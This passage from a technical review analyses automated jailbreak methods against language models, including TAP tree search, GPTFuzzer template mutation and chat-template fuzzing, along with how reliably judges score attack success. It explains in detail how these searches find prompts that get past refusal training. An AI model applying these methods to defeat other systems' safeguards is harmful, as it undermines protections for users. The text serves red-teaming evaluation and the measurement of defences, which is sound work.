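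Suppose a round produces 40 prompts for the marigold test. Twenty-eight ask for the code word, and the chatbot refuses them all, so each scores 1. The other twelve have gone off topic and ask general questions about flowers. The chatbot answers them, and a judge that gives some credit for a helpful reply scores them 3. Questions about flowers therefore take all ten places, and every prompt that asks for the code word is dropped.

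Off-topic prompts are also likely to make the next round worse. Mehrotra and colleagues observed that a prompt was up to 50% more likely to be off-topic if the one before it had been, so the attacker model was not learning from these failures. Removing off-topic prompts early therefore keeps them out of the histories the attacker model works from, and also saves queries.

The result for branching is harder to interpret. A search with b = 1 sends few queries, so Mehrotra and colleagues repeated it 40 times for each objective and counted a success if any repeat succeeded. All 40 repeats failed for 52% of objectives. The reported average was 33.1 queries per objective. Even if the failed objectives had used all the queries, they would have averaged about 64 each, or 1.6 per repeat, although the depth limit allowed ten per repeat.

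Most of the repeats must have ended almost at once, probably because the tree has only one leaf when b = 1. If the evaluator rejects the only new prompt, the search has nothing to continue from. If half of all rewrites were off-topic, a round with b = 1 would end the search half the time. With b = 4 and independent rewrites, all four would be off-topic only once in 16 rounds, even from a single leaf. Branching therefore contributes to the 36-point difference in two ways, by offering more rewrites to choose from and by letting the search continue when some of them fail the topic check. The paper doesn't include a variant that asks for another rewrite after each rejection, which would separate the two effects.

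Ranking by score seems to have contributed little. In another test, the judge gave only a yes or no instead of a score from 1 to 10. All unsuccessful prompts then tie, so the choice of which ten to keep is arbitrary. TAP still succeeded on 86% of objectives with 23.4 queries, about the same as with graded scores. Panfilov and colleagues similarly found that better judges hardly changed PAIR's success rate. In TAP, one reason is that the limit of ten takes effect late. With b = 4, the first round sends at most four prompts and the second at most 16, so the limit cannot remove anything until the second round is over. Many searches on the easier targets would have finished by then.

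The attacker model's instructions also mattered less than the search. With simpler instructions that left out the detailed examples, TAP succeeded on 82% of objectives, though it needed 35.0 queries on average. PAIR, with the full instructions, succeeded on 44% and averaged 47.1 queries.

### Sending TAP's prompts to other models

Mehrotra and colleagues sent the prompts that had worked on Vicuna, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, unchanged, to the other targets. The table gives selected results as the number of prompts that worked out of the number sent.

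| Found on | Sent to | TAP | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 | 24 of 42 (57%) | 18 of 22 (82%) |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4o | 31 of 45 (69%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | 5 of 45 (11%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| Vicuna | GPT-4o | 20 of 49 (41%) | 10 of 47 (21%) |
| Vicuna | GPT-4 | 7 of 49 (14%) | 8 of 47 (17%) |
| Vicuna | Claude 3 Opus | 4 of 49 (8%) | 2 of 47 (4%) |

Neither TAP's nor PAIR's prompts transfer consistently better to other models. TAP often has more prompts that work on other models because it found more to begin with. Where PAIR has the higher transfer rate, Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that it had succeeded only on objectives that are easier on any model. No prompt from either method transferred to Llama-2.

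The transfer rates are probably somewhat inflated. GPT-4's verdicts varied between calls, so Mehrotra and colleagues asked for ten verdicts on each transferred prompt and counted a success if any was positive. Even so, stored prompts worked much less well than a live search against Claude 3 Opus, the most resistant of the newer targets. TAP succeeded on 30 of the 50 objectives when run directly against the model, while no set of stored prompts from either method succeeded on more than seven.

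## Mutation-based fuzzing of jailbreak templates

PAIR and TAP write new prompts from scratch for each objective. GPTFuzzer, which Yu and colleagues released in September 2023, instead searches for reusable templates, each with a blank that can hold any question. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes essentially the same program under a different name and repeats the main experiments with new questions and five runs of each test.

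### The parts of the fuzzer

GPTFuzzer takes its structure from AFL, a widely used fuzzer for ordinary software.

| Part | Software fuzzer | GPTFuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Seed pool | sample input files | jailbreak templates written by people |
| Seed selection | favours inputs that reached new code | favours templates that have succeeded before |
| Mutation | flips bits or splices two files | a language model rewrites the template |
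| Execution | runs the program on the new input | puts a question in the blank and queries the target |
| Sign of failure | a crash | a positive verdict from the judge |
| Reason to keep an input | a crash or a new path through the code | at least one success |

ChatGPT rewrites the templates, and Yu and colleagues trained a small classifier to act as the judge. The program discards templates that fail and keeps successful ones, which ChatGPT can rewrite again in later rounds.

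The first pool held 77 templates that people had written and shared online. Yu and colleagues excluded any that suited only one question. They also converted those that needed several messages into single-message versions, so each test of a template on a question takes exactly one query.

GPTFuzzer can also test each new template on a set of questions. The template's reward is then the share of questions on which it succeeds, so a template that works on 18 of 20 gets a reward of 0.9.

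### Searching without code coverage

Software fuzzers depend heavily on code coverage, the record of which parts of a program each input reached. *Evolutionary Mutation-based Fuzzing as Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a short program that checks whether its input starts with "x", then whether the second letter is "a", then whether the third is "f". Three random lower-case letters have one chance in 17,576 of passing all three checks. A fuzzer that tracks coverage detects that any input starting with "x" reaches new code, keeps that input and works on the second letter. If it tries the letters in order, it needs at most 78 attempts.

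GPTFuzzer has no such record of partial progress. With a single question, a reply that came close to breaking the rules scores 0, the same as a flat refusal. The search also ends at the first success, so if each question starts with a fresh pool, no new template joins it in time to be useful, and every seed's average reward stays at zero. The program makes one-step rewrites of the original templates until one works. Using 100 different questions partly makes up for the missing coverage, because a template that works on three of them scores 0.03 and becomes a starting point for further rewrites.

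The judge's verdict is also a less reliable signal than a crash. If the judge misclassifies a refusal as a success, the template joins the pool and later rounds waste queries on its descendants. It is also hard to count the weaknesses a run has found. Crashes in different parts of a program usually come from different bugs, but two successful templates may be versions of the same trick, and the replies don't show whether they are.

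A tester with the model's weights could measure neuron coverage instead. Its simplest form is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds some threshold on at least one test input. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, found that ordinary prompts and jailbreaks produce clearly different coverage, and built a detector that told them apart with about 94% accuracy. But a measure that recognises jailbreaks well may not be a good guide to finding new ones.

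*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of neuron coverage on language models including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. Inputs designed to cause errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless random changes, so nearly all of the increase came from the inputs being new. Using coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more adversarial inputs, 4.56% more according to the paper's abstract and 3.35% more according to its introduction. On this evidence, black-box testers lose little by not seeing the neurons, at least with existing coverage measures.

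### Choosing the next seed

Yu and colleagues compared four ways to pick a template from the pool. The two simplest, picking at random and taking templates in turn (round robin), don't use earlier results.

The third, UCB (upper confidence bound), gives each seed a score and picks the highest:

score = r + c · √(2 ln N / (n + 1)).

Here r is the seed's average reward so far, n is the number of times the program has picked the seed, N is the total number of rounds and c is a constant that sets the weight of the second term. The first term favours seeds with high average rewards, while the second favours seeds with few tries, whose averages are still uncertain.

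Suppose the pool holds two seeds after 53 rounds, and c is 0.5. The program has picked seed A 49 times, with an average reward of 0.40, and seed B four times, with an average of 0.20. Since 2 ln 53 is about 7.94, the scores are

A: 0.40 + 0.5 × √(7.94 / 50) ≈ 0.60

B: 0.20 + 0.5 × √(7.94 / 5) ≈ 0.83.

The program picks B, although A's average is twice as high, because four tries are too few to estimate B's average reliably. If B's average stays at 0.20, the program picks it eight times in a row before A's score is higher again. With c at 0.1, A would score 0.44 and B 0.33, so the program would return to A immediately.

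UCB can still get stuck on one family of templates, because it picks a seed more often after early success, and that seed's rewrites fill the pool. To spread the search, Yu and colleagues designed MCTS-Explore, a variant of Monte Carlo tree search. It arranges the templates in a tree, with each rewrite below the template it came from. The program starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the best UCB-style score. In standard Monte Carlo tree search, it continues until it reaches a template with no children, which becomes the next seed. After the test, the program updates the average reward of every template on the path.

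Once a template has produced one successful rewrite, the standard method never picks it again, because the template is no longer at the end of a branch. Zhao and colleagues solved the same problem for software inputs by giving each input an extra end node that stands for the input itself. MCTS-Explore instead stops at each template along the way with probability p. *LLM-Fuzzer* sets p = 0.1, so a path with three templates before the last one stops early 27% of the time.

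MCTS-Explore also reduces the reward for long lineages. A successful template earns

max(reward − α × length, β),

where length is the number of nodes on the path, including the root. In the 2024 experiments, α was 0.1 and β was 0.2. A template that works on 90% of questions earns 0.6 on a path of three nodes but only 0.3 on a path of six, which pushes the search towards younger branches. The minimum β ensures that a success always counts for something, but it also hides differences between templates. On a path of three nodes, a template that works on 1% of questions and one that works on 50% both earn 0.2.

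The next table compares the methods on Llama-2-7B with 100 questions and a budget of 50,000 queries. The top-1 rate is the share of questions on which the best template succeeds, and the top-5 rate is the share on which at least one of the five best templates succeeds.

| Seed selection | Top-1, 2023 | Top-5, 2023 | Top-1, 2024 | Top-5, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37% | 55% | 34% | 56% |
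| Round robin | 29% | 59% | 29% | 57% |
| UCB | 55% | 81% | 54% | 82% |
| Standard tree search | – | – | 50% | 78% |
| MCTS-Explore | 60% | 87% | 58% | 85% |

Most of the improvement comes from using past rewards, since UCB beats random choice by about 20 points in both years. MCTS-Explore adds another four or five points to the top-1 rate. In 2024 its results had a standard deviation of three points between runs, so its lead over UCB is plausible but not certain. The family tree does not seem to help by itself, because the standard tree search did slightly worse than UCB. If MCTS-Explore has a real advantage, it comes from the two changes that spread the search.

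### Five ways to rewrite a template

GPTFuzzer uses a language model to rewrite templates, because random changes to bits or characters would turn them into nonsense. The model runs at a temperature of one, like PAIR's attacker model, so its rewrites vary. For each rewrite, GPTFuzzer randomly picks one of five operators, or kinds of rewriting instruction.

Yu and colleagues first ran the fuzzer with one operator at a time, then in 2024 with all but one, leaving out a different operator each time. The table shows top-1 rates on Llama-2-7B.

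| Operator | What it does | Only this operator, 2023 | All except this one, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | writes a new template in a similar style | 37% | 54% |
| Crossover | combines two templates into one | 47% | 52% |
| Expand | adds text at the beginning | 39% | 51% |
| Shorten | condenses the template | 23% | 55% |
| Rephrase | rewords it and keeps the meaning | 32% | 56% |
| All five together | | 60% | 58% |

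Crossover performed best of the five operators when used alone, which Yu and colleagues attribute to its ability to join two existing templates. Removing it lowered performance by only about five points. No operator is essential, but each does much worse alone than all five do together, so the benefit seems to come from the mixture. Removing shorten or rephrase changed performance by no more than the normal variation between runs, so the results do not really establish Yu and colleagues' claim that both are useful.

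### How much depends on the first seeds

Before any fuzzing, Yu and colleagues tried all 77 human templates on 100 questions. On Vicuna-7B and ChatGPT, every question had at least one template that worked, and the best single template worked on 99 of them, so there was little for fuzzing to improve. Llama-2-7B was much more resistant. At least one template worked on 54 of the questions, and 47 of the 77 templates never succeeded.

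Yu and colleagues then ran the fuzzer on the 46 remaining questions, with up to 500 queries for each, and compared four sets of starting seeds. In a separate test, they used all 100 questions with a shared limit of 50,000 queries.

| Starting seeds | Solved, of 46 | Mean queries | Top-1, 100 questions | Top-5, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 43 | 178 | 60% | 87% |
| The 30 that had worked at least once | 45 | 106 | 47% | 90% |
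| The best five | 46 | 22 | 57% | 96% |
| The 47 that had never worked | 21 | 359 | 53% | 93% |
| Human templates without fuzzing | 0 | – | 20% | 47% |

With a small query budget, the five best seeds led to success on every question in about 22 queries, while the 47 failed seeds led to success on fewer than half. The 22 queries exclude the 7,700 used to identify the best seeds, which add about 167 for each of the 46 questions. A tester who had to rank the templates first would save little compared with starting from all 77, unless the ranking could be reused in later tests.

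In the test with 100 questions, even the failed seeds led to a top-5 rate of 93%, so a template that fails unmodified can still be a useful starting point. The failed seeds also had a higher top-1 rate than the 30 that had worked, so the top-1 rates did not follow seed quality. With 50,000 queries, enough to try 500 templates on every question, the starting point seems to matter much less.

These top-1 and top-5 rates are probably somewhat too high for new questions, because the fuzzer picked its best templates on the same 100 questions that produced the rates. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment, in which they ran the fuzzer on three models at once, kept only templates that worked on all three, and tried the best five on 100 new questions. Counting a question as a success if any of the five templates worked, the success rate was 100% for ChatGPT, more than 90% for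 Claude 2 and more than 60% for GPT-4. PAIR's transferred prompts, by contrast, never worked on Claude 2, but the two papers used different questions and judges.

The best human templates came second in that comparison, ahead of the transferred GCG suffixes, so some of GPTFuzzer's success comes from its human-written seeds. In 2024, Yu and colleagues tried to reduce that advantage by choosing 100 questions on which none of the 77 templates had worked, either on Llama-2-7B or on a newer version of GPT-3.5. With up to 500 queries per question, the fuzzer found working jailbreaks for an average of 90 questions on Llama-2 and about 97 on GPT-3.5. This is stronger evidence that rewriting itself helps, but the fuzzer still started from human templates, and each original template had only one attempt per question.

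Old seeds also become less useful as models change. *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (2025) replaced the 77 templates with 48 that GPTFuzzer had produced in earlier successful attacks. The fuzzer then did better on Llama-2-7B and needed fewer queries. A GPTFuzzer scan report is therefore incomplete without the seed list, much as a PAIR result is incomplete without the attacker model.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the fuzzer depends on human-written seeds. New templates tend to share the expressions and structure of the old ones, so the fuzzer is unlikely to discover an entirely new kind of attack. It also leaves the question unchanged, so a simple keyword filter might catch the prompt. It sends so many queries that a provider may block the tester's account.

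### What later fuzzers changed

Many of those queries come from testing every new template on every question. *TurboFuzzLLM* (Goel, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Amazon Web Services, tested GPTFuzzer on 200 questions with a total budget of 4,000 queries. That budget covers about 20 templates at 200 queries each, or a few more because the program drops questions it has already solved. With GPT-4o as the target, GPTFuzzer succeeded on 28% of the questions. TurboFuzzLLM, which adds new operators and learns which seeds and operators work best, succeeded on 98%.

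TurboFuzzLLM's most important change was a simple rule: it abandons a template that fails on roughly the first tenth of the questions. Without this rule, its success rate on GPT-4o fell from 98% to 31%. The rate fell to 54% without the new operators and to 76% without the new selection methods. GPTFuzzer reached 69% with five times the query budget, so its low score in the main test reflects how it used its queries as much as GPT-4o's resistance.

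Goel and colleagues also trained Gemma 7B, a small open-weight model from Google, to give safe replies to 1,171 prompts that had jailbroken it. When they ran the fuzzer again with the same budget, its success rate fell from 100% to 26%. Both runs used questions that also appeared in the training data, so the model may be less robust on other questions. The paper does not report whether the trained model refused more harmless requests.

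*Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) saves queries by using an open-weight model to estimate how likely the target is to refuse a prompt. This works because different models tend to refuse the same prompts. The estimates help guide the fuzzing without access to the target's weights.

Other fuzzers don't use human-written jailbreak templates. *PAPILLON* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts with an empty pool and has a language model write prompts around each question. It reports success rates of over 80% on GPT-4 and 74% on Gemini Pro. But prompts that depend on the question are harder to reuse, and reusable templates were the main attraction of GPTFuzzer.

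*TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, April 2026) introduced a fuzzer that changes the chat template instead of a jailbreak template. A chat model reads a conversation as one string of text, and the chat template is the fixed format that marks who is speaking, where each message begins and ends, and where the model should reply. The fuzzer starts from the developer's default format and alters parts of it, such as the speaker labels or the boundaries between messages. It needs no human-written jailbreaks as seeds, although people wrote a few examples for the model that proposes the changes.

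Damaging the format can also make a model produce gibberish, so Shen and colleagues track accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions as well as attack success. Their modified version of MCTS-Explore adds a new template to the tree only if the template has an above-average success rate and hardly affects accuracy. The search also regularly removes branches that have stopped improving.

On twelve open-weight models, TemplateFuzz had an average top-5 rate of 98.2%, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.1%. GPTFuzzer averaged about 89%, and TurboFuzzLLM, which was designed to improve on GPTFuzzer, averaged about 84%. TurboFuzzLLM probably scored lower because each method tried 100 templates on 520 questions, so it gained nothing from saving queries. In a second test, which allowed at most 50 queries per question on Llama-2-7B, TemplateFuzz solved 45 of 50 questions, TurboFuzzLLM solved 20,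 and GPTFuzzer solved eight.

TemplateFuzz's 45 successes may also have needed more preparation than the limit of 50 queries suggests. The program has a learning phase, in which it estimates how well each kind of change works. This phase takes up to 30 rounds on the full set of 520 questions, or 15,600 queries. If the smaller test relied on those estimates, its query counts leave out most of the queries used.

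The results on open-weight models also assume more access than a black-box tester has. Anyone who runs such a model can change its chat template, but a customer of a commercial chatbot usually cannot. On five commercial models, Shen and colleagues could only imitate the altered format inside an ordinary prompt, and they report success rates of 80% to 100%. For a scanner, what someone could do with a downloaded model is a separate finding from what an ordinary user could do through the public interface.

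The latest work also questions whether success rate should be the only goal. *REPRO* (2026) describes a method that keeps a population of prompts, combines them and makes coverage an explicit objective next to success. Its comparison table lists GPTFuzzer as pursuing success alone, which is fair, since GPTFuzzer's measures of variety affect only how it searches. (The table also says that GPTFuzzer does not combine templates, but crossover has been one of its five operators from the start.)

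## How the loop decides that an attack succeeded

PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzzer use a judge both to steer the search and to measure the success rate that the tester reports. The judge's verdicts end a PAIR stream, decide which TAP branches are kept, and admit templates to GPTFuzzer's pool. In most of the experiments described so far, a single judge served both purposes.

Mehrotra and colleagues varied the judge that steers TAP's search while using GPT-4 to grade the final results. With GPT-4 also steering, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests against GPT-4 Turbo. When they instead steered with a list of refusal phrases, counting any reply without a phrase such as "I cannot" as a success, the success rate fell to 4% and the average number of queries per search fell from 22.5 to 5.6. (This version also left out the topic check.) GPT-3.5 did no better as the steering judge. Both the phrase list and GPT-3.5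 accepted replies that were not real successes, which ended the searches almost at once.

The searches averaged 5.6 queries, so very few can have run their full course, and the phrase list must have declared success nearly every time. If the list had also done the final count, nearly all of these searches would have counted as successes. When the same judge decides when to stop a search and does the final count, the results don't reveal its errors, because the loop discards every reply the judge rejects and stops at the first one it accepts, whether or not the judge was right.

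### What counts as a success

Yu and colleagues sort replies into four grades. Suppose a tester uses a template that asks the shop's chatbot to talk like a pirate and then asks for the code word.

| Grade | The chatbot's reply | Counts as a success? |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | declines to discuss code words | no |
| Partial refusal | talks like a pirate but does not give the word | no |
| Partial compliance | gives the word, with a warning not to share it | yes |
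| Full compliance | gives the word without any warning | yes |

A search for "marigold" would get all four right. With an open-ended request, the two middle grades are the hard ones to assign, because a partial refusal may contain none of the usual refusal phrases and a partial compliance may contain several.

Yu and colleagues' grades do not measure the quality of the forbidden content. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that this matters, because in many reported successes the model does not refuse but gives a vague, incoherent or useless answer. When they tried to reproduce an attack with a published success rate of 43% on GPT-4, most of the answers had no real content.

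Their judge, StrongREJECT, asks a language model whether the reply is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is. The two ratings run from 1 to 5, and the program rescales them to between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A refusal sets "refused" to 1, so the score is 0. A reply rated 4 for being specific and 3 for being convincing has rescaled ratings of 0.75 and 0.5, and scores about 0.63.

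Souly and colleagues also found that the jailbreak methods best at preventing refusals tended to make the answers worse, which helps explain the empty successes. They tested 37 methods and saw this both in a model without safety training, which would have answered without a jailbreak, and in GPT-4o on harmless multiple-choice questions. PAIR was one of the few methods that still got good answers from models with safety training.

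Other researchers deliberately ignore quality. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues told their labellers to assess whether the model was complying, even if the instructions it gave would fail in practice. That standard suits a developer who wants to know whether refusal training holds, while StrongREJECT's is closer to measuring what an attacker would gain. Two judges can therefore correctly rate the same reply a clear success by the first standard and nearly worthless by the second.

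### How often judges are wrong

Chao and colleagues tested six possible judges for PAIR on 100 pairs of prompts and replies. About half of the pairs were real jailbreaks, according to a majority vote of three experts. Yu and colleagues tested five judges on 1,540 replies they labelled themselves. In the table, the false positive rate is the share of failed attacks that the judge counted as successes, and the miss rate is the share of successful attacks that it rejected.

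| Judge | Agreement with people | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chao and colleagues, 100 pairs** | | | |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Llama-13B classifier | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Refusal phrases | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| BERT classifier | 66% | 4% | 74% |
| **Yu and colleagues, 1,540 replies** | | | |
| RoBERTa classifier | 96% | 3% | 6% |
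| GPT-4 | 92% | 8% | 8% |
| ChatGPT | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| Refusal phrases | 71% | 9% | 66% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 68% | 3% | 87% |

Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard as the judge for the 2024 version of PAIR, although GPT-4 agreed with people more often. They wanted few false positives, and a judge with public weights so that others could repeat the experiment. They write that Llama Guard had the lowest false positive rate, but its rate was 7% and the BERT classifier's was 4%. The test had only about 50 failed attacks, so this is a difference of one or two replies.

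Yu and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, as a classifier. It had an advantage in their test because it had learned from ChatGPT's replies to the same 77 templates, and only the questions were new. In a fuzzing run it has to judge replies to rewritten templates, often from a different model, so it may do worse than the 96% it scored in the test. Speed was another reason to use RoBERTa, which judged the 1,540 replies in 37 seconds, compared with 87 minutes for GPT-4. At those speeds, 50,000 verdicts would take RoBERTa about 20 minutes and GPT-4 about 47 hours.

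Matching refusal phrases produced opposite errors in the two tests. Chao and colleagues' list counted too many failed attacks as successes, while Yu and colleagues' list missed two thirds of the real successes, probably in part because many replies combined forbidden content with a warning. Phrase matching also overstated success in a test by Souly and colleagues, where it scored 1,361 replies an average of 0.48 higher than humans did on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester therefore cannot treat the success rate from a phrase list as either an upper or a lower limit on the true rate.

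With the instructions that PAIR originally gave its GPT-4 judge, and that TAP also uses, replies were scored 0.15 too high in the same comparison. Inflated scores don't always produce false successes, because PAIR and TAP counted an attack as successful only if it scored 10 out of 10. StrongREJECT and the classifier supplied with the HarmBench requests were almost unbiased on average.

Later studies show how far the choice of judge can move a result. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four judges on 596 replies that people had labelled. Gao reports precision, the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are correct, and recall, the share of real successes that it finds. Those figures imply the success rate that each judge would have reported:

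| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

Every row uses the same replies. The three general-purpose models are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so larger models with tuned instructions might do much better. The HarmBench classifier also had an advantage because its makers built this set of replies to test it.

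*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared five judging methods, running them all on the same model to reduce its effect on the results. The best, JADES, splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. It matched human judgments on 92% of 400 replies and 95% of another 330, with false positive rates of 6% and 4%. StrongREJECT came second on both sets, and methods that ask for a single overall verdict did worse. The first set came from the same paper as JADES, which may have favoured it, but JADES also did best on the second set, which came from the makers of a rival judge.

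The second set excluded refusals and contained only 73 successes. A judge that labeled every attack a failure would have been right 78% of the time, so JailbreakBench's judge, with 86% accuracy, was only 8 percentage points better. More than a third of the attacks it labeled successful had failed.

Schwinn and colleagues found judges much less accurate. They tested four, including the HarmBench classifier, on 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, and on average the judges did only slightly better than chance. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% on one group of replies, compared with about 90% in Gao's test and 88% on Mu's first set. The difference is probably due mainly to how the replies were selected. People labelled only replies that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed nearly all the easy refusals. The result therefore describes accuracy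 on hard cases, not over a whole scan. But the hard cases determine the success rate, because they are the replies that a judge might accept.

A judge's tendencies can also differ between tests. Llama Guard was cautious about labelling attacks successful in Chao and colleagues' test, but it marked many harmless answers as unsafe in *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks. Two newer judges in that study gave success rates about 30% apart for the same two models.

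### What repeated tries do to a small error

PAIR's 2024 settings allow 90 queries per objective, and one false positive is enough to record a success. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 90 failed attempts is 1 − (0.99)^90, or about 60%.

A scan of 100 objectives against a target that resists every attack would then report about 60 successes. With 20 queries per objective, it would report about 18. A larger query budget therefore raises the reported success rate even when no attack works.

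Errors are rarely independent, though, and when they cluster on certain objectives, fewer objectives end up with a false success. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 10% of failed replies on one objective in ten, and none on the others. Its average false positive rate is still 1%, but after 90 tries per objective, only about 10% of objectives have a false success. If all its errors fall on 1% of objectives, where it accepts every reply, the share with a false success stays at 1% however many prompts the loop sends.

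Chao and colleagues' results show that false positives can be strongly clustered. Llama Guard had a false positive rate of 7% in their labelled test, which over 90 independent tries would produce a false success on nearly every objective. Yet PAIR recorded no successes on Claude-2, so Llama Guard judged 9,000 replies, 90 for each of 100 objectives, without a false positive. It evidently does not mistake plain refusals for successes. It is more likely to err on borderline replies, which were probably far more common in the labelled test than among Claude-2's answers.

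Clustering of the judge's errors is less reassuring when a loop keeps high-scoring prompts, because the search may move towards replies that the judge gets wrong. In Schwinn and colleagues' study, people rated 5,205 of the 6,642 flagged replies, or 78%, as harmless. (The paper attaches its two percentages to the wrong counts.) Best-of-N, one of the attacks, tries up to 10,000 prompts per request. It had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared on the small model Gemma-3-1B, but the lowest after a correction for false positives.

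Schwinn and colleagues class PAIR as independent of the judge's feedback, but PAIR's algorithm passes the judge's score back to the attacker model. Panfilov and colleagues found that attacker models made little use of the score, which suggests that PAIR does not optimize strongly toward the judge's errors. However, PAIR still stops at the first response that the judge wrongly scores as a success.

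Repeated tries do less harm when a judge misses real successes. Llama Guard missed 47% of them in Chao and colleagues' test. If three attacks in a run truly succeed and the misses are independent, Llama Guard misses all three only about 10% of the time. This supports Chao and colleagues' decision to put a low false positive rate ahead of overall agreement. The drawbacks are extra queries and too low a score for targets that fail only once or twice in 90 tries.

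### Why rates from different papers do not compare

PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 is 48% in the 2024 version of its own paper and 60% in the TAP paper, but the two tests differed in almost every way.

| | Chao and colleagues | Mehrotra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 48% | 60% |
| Judge | Llama Guard | GPT-4 |
| Requests | 100 from JailbreakBench | 50 from AdvBench |
| Version of GPT-4 | 0125-preview | 0613 |
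| Attacker model | Mixtral | Vicuna-13B |
| Query budget | 90 | 60 |

The target's name is also misleading, because Chao and colleagues call version 0125-preview "GPT-4" when it is the target and "GPT-4-Turbo" when it is a judge. The closest match in the TAP paper is therefore GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier preview version. PAIR succeeded against it 44% of the time. That is close to 48%, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because the two papers used different judges, requests, attacker models and budgets.

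Results within a single paper can also depend on the judge. Mehrotra and colleagues' hand grading, which narrowed TAP's lead on GPT-4, also changed how the targets compare under PAIR:

| Target | PAIR success, GPT-4 as judge | PAIR success, people as judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 62% |
| PaLM-2 | 86% | 62% |
| Gemini Pro | 81% | 62% |

GPT-4's scores made PaLM-2 look almost twice as vulnerable as GPT-4 Turbo, but human judges found practically no difference in vulnerability among the five targets. A developer who used GPT-4's scores to choose the most robust of the five would have based the choice mostly on GPT-4's errors.

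The choice of judge can also distort rankings of attacks. Souly and colleagues ranked jailbreak methods on GPT-3.5 by human scores and by each judge's scores, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. StrongREJECT's two versions scored 0.85 and 0.90, while PAIR's judge instructions scored 0.25. Checking for refusal phrases scored −0.39, so methods that ranked higher by that measure tended to rank lower by human scores.

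### Detectors in scanners

Scanners package judges with their attacks, and users may never look at the judges. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) checked the judges in garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval. They ran the tools' attacks on four models and labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand. Every tool made substantial errors. Garak's detectors, which relied mainly on matching strings, did worst, with an error rate of up to 37% in detecting successful attacks.

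For one group of garak's tests on the model Command R, the reported success rate was 23% with a margin of error of 26 points, so the result does not show whether the model has a problem. Brokman and colleagues found PyRIT's judges, which are language models, the most reliable. But the exact ranking is uncertain because some of the published margins of error are as small as 0.01%, and a thousand labels spread over 40 combinations of test and model are too few to establish margins that small.

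In one example, a detector missed a successful attack because it searched for a certain name followed by a colon, and the reply left out the colon. Another detector treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal in a reply that used it while agreeing to the request. Language-model judges made different errors. One identified the harmful part of a reply but did not count it as a success because another part contained a refusal. Another marked a proper refusal as a failure of the target because an automatically written rule required the reply to include a reporting mechanism for users.

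These results are for late-2024 versions of the tools, which have changed since. The examples are still a reason to read a sample of replies before trusting a scan's totals.

### Checking the verdicts

Human review is the most direct remedy, and it can be a small job. A scan of 100 objectives that stops at the first success for each objective flags at most 100 replies, which one person can read. To estimate how many successes the judge missed, the reviewer also needs a random sample of the replies it rejected. Reviewers make mistakes too. Chao and colleagues' three experts agreed 95% of the time, even though most refusals could be recognised without specialist knowledge.

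Success is harder to judge in technical subjects. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested a combination of three automatic judges against 600 jailbreak attempts labelled by hand. The judges agreed with the labels 89% of the time, and the false positive rate was below 5% for every model. But they missed 33% of the successes in biology, compared with 11% in cybersecurity. The labellers were experts in testing models, not in biology, so some of their labels may be wrong. Every disagreement was labelled again with the earlier verdicts hidden. This can correct a wrong label if the judges disagreed with it, but not if they made the same mistake.

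A second judge can recheck successes with few extra calls because it reads only the replies that the first has accepted. If Llama Guard and GPT-4 had the error rates from Chao and colleagues' test, and their errors were independent, both would accept a failed attack only 1.1% of the time (7% × 16%). However, both would accept only 49% of real successes. In practice, judges share errors, so the gain is smaller and a panel's agreement is weak evidence that its verdict is correct. When three of the four judges in Schwinn and colleagues' study were all wrong about a reply, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time.

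Held-out scoring uses one judge to guide the search and a second, which plays no part in the search, to produce the reported success rate. This way, the search isn't scored by the same judge whose errors it may have exploited. But the second judge can't correct for a search that stopped too early, as the phrase-list version of TAP did. To avoid this, the program can resume the search whenever the second judge rejects a success, although that judge then influences the search and is no longer fully held out.

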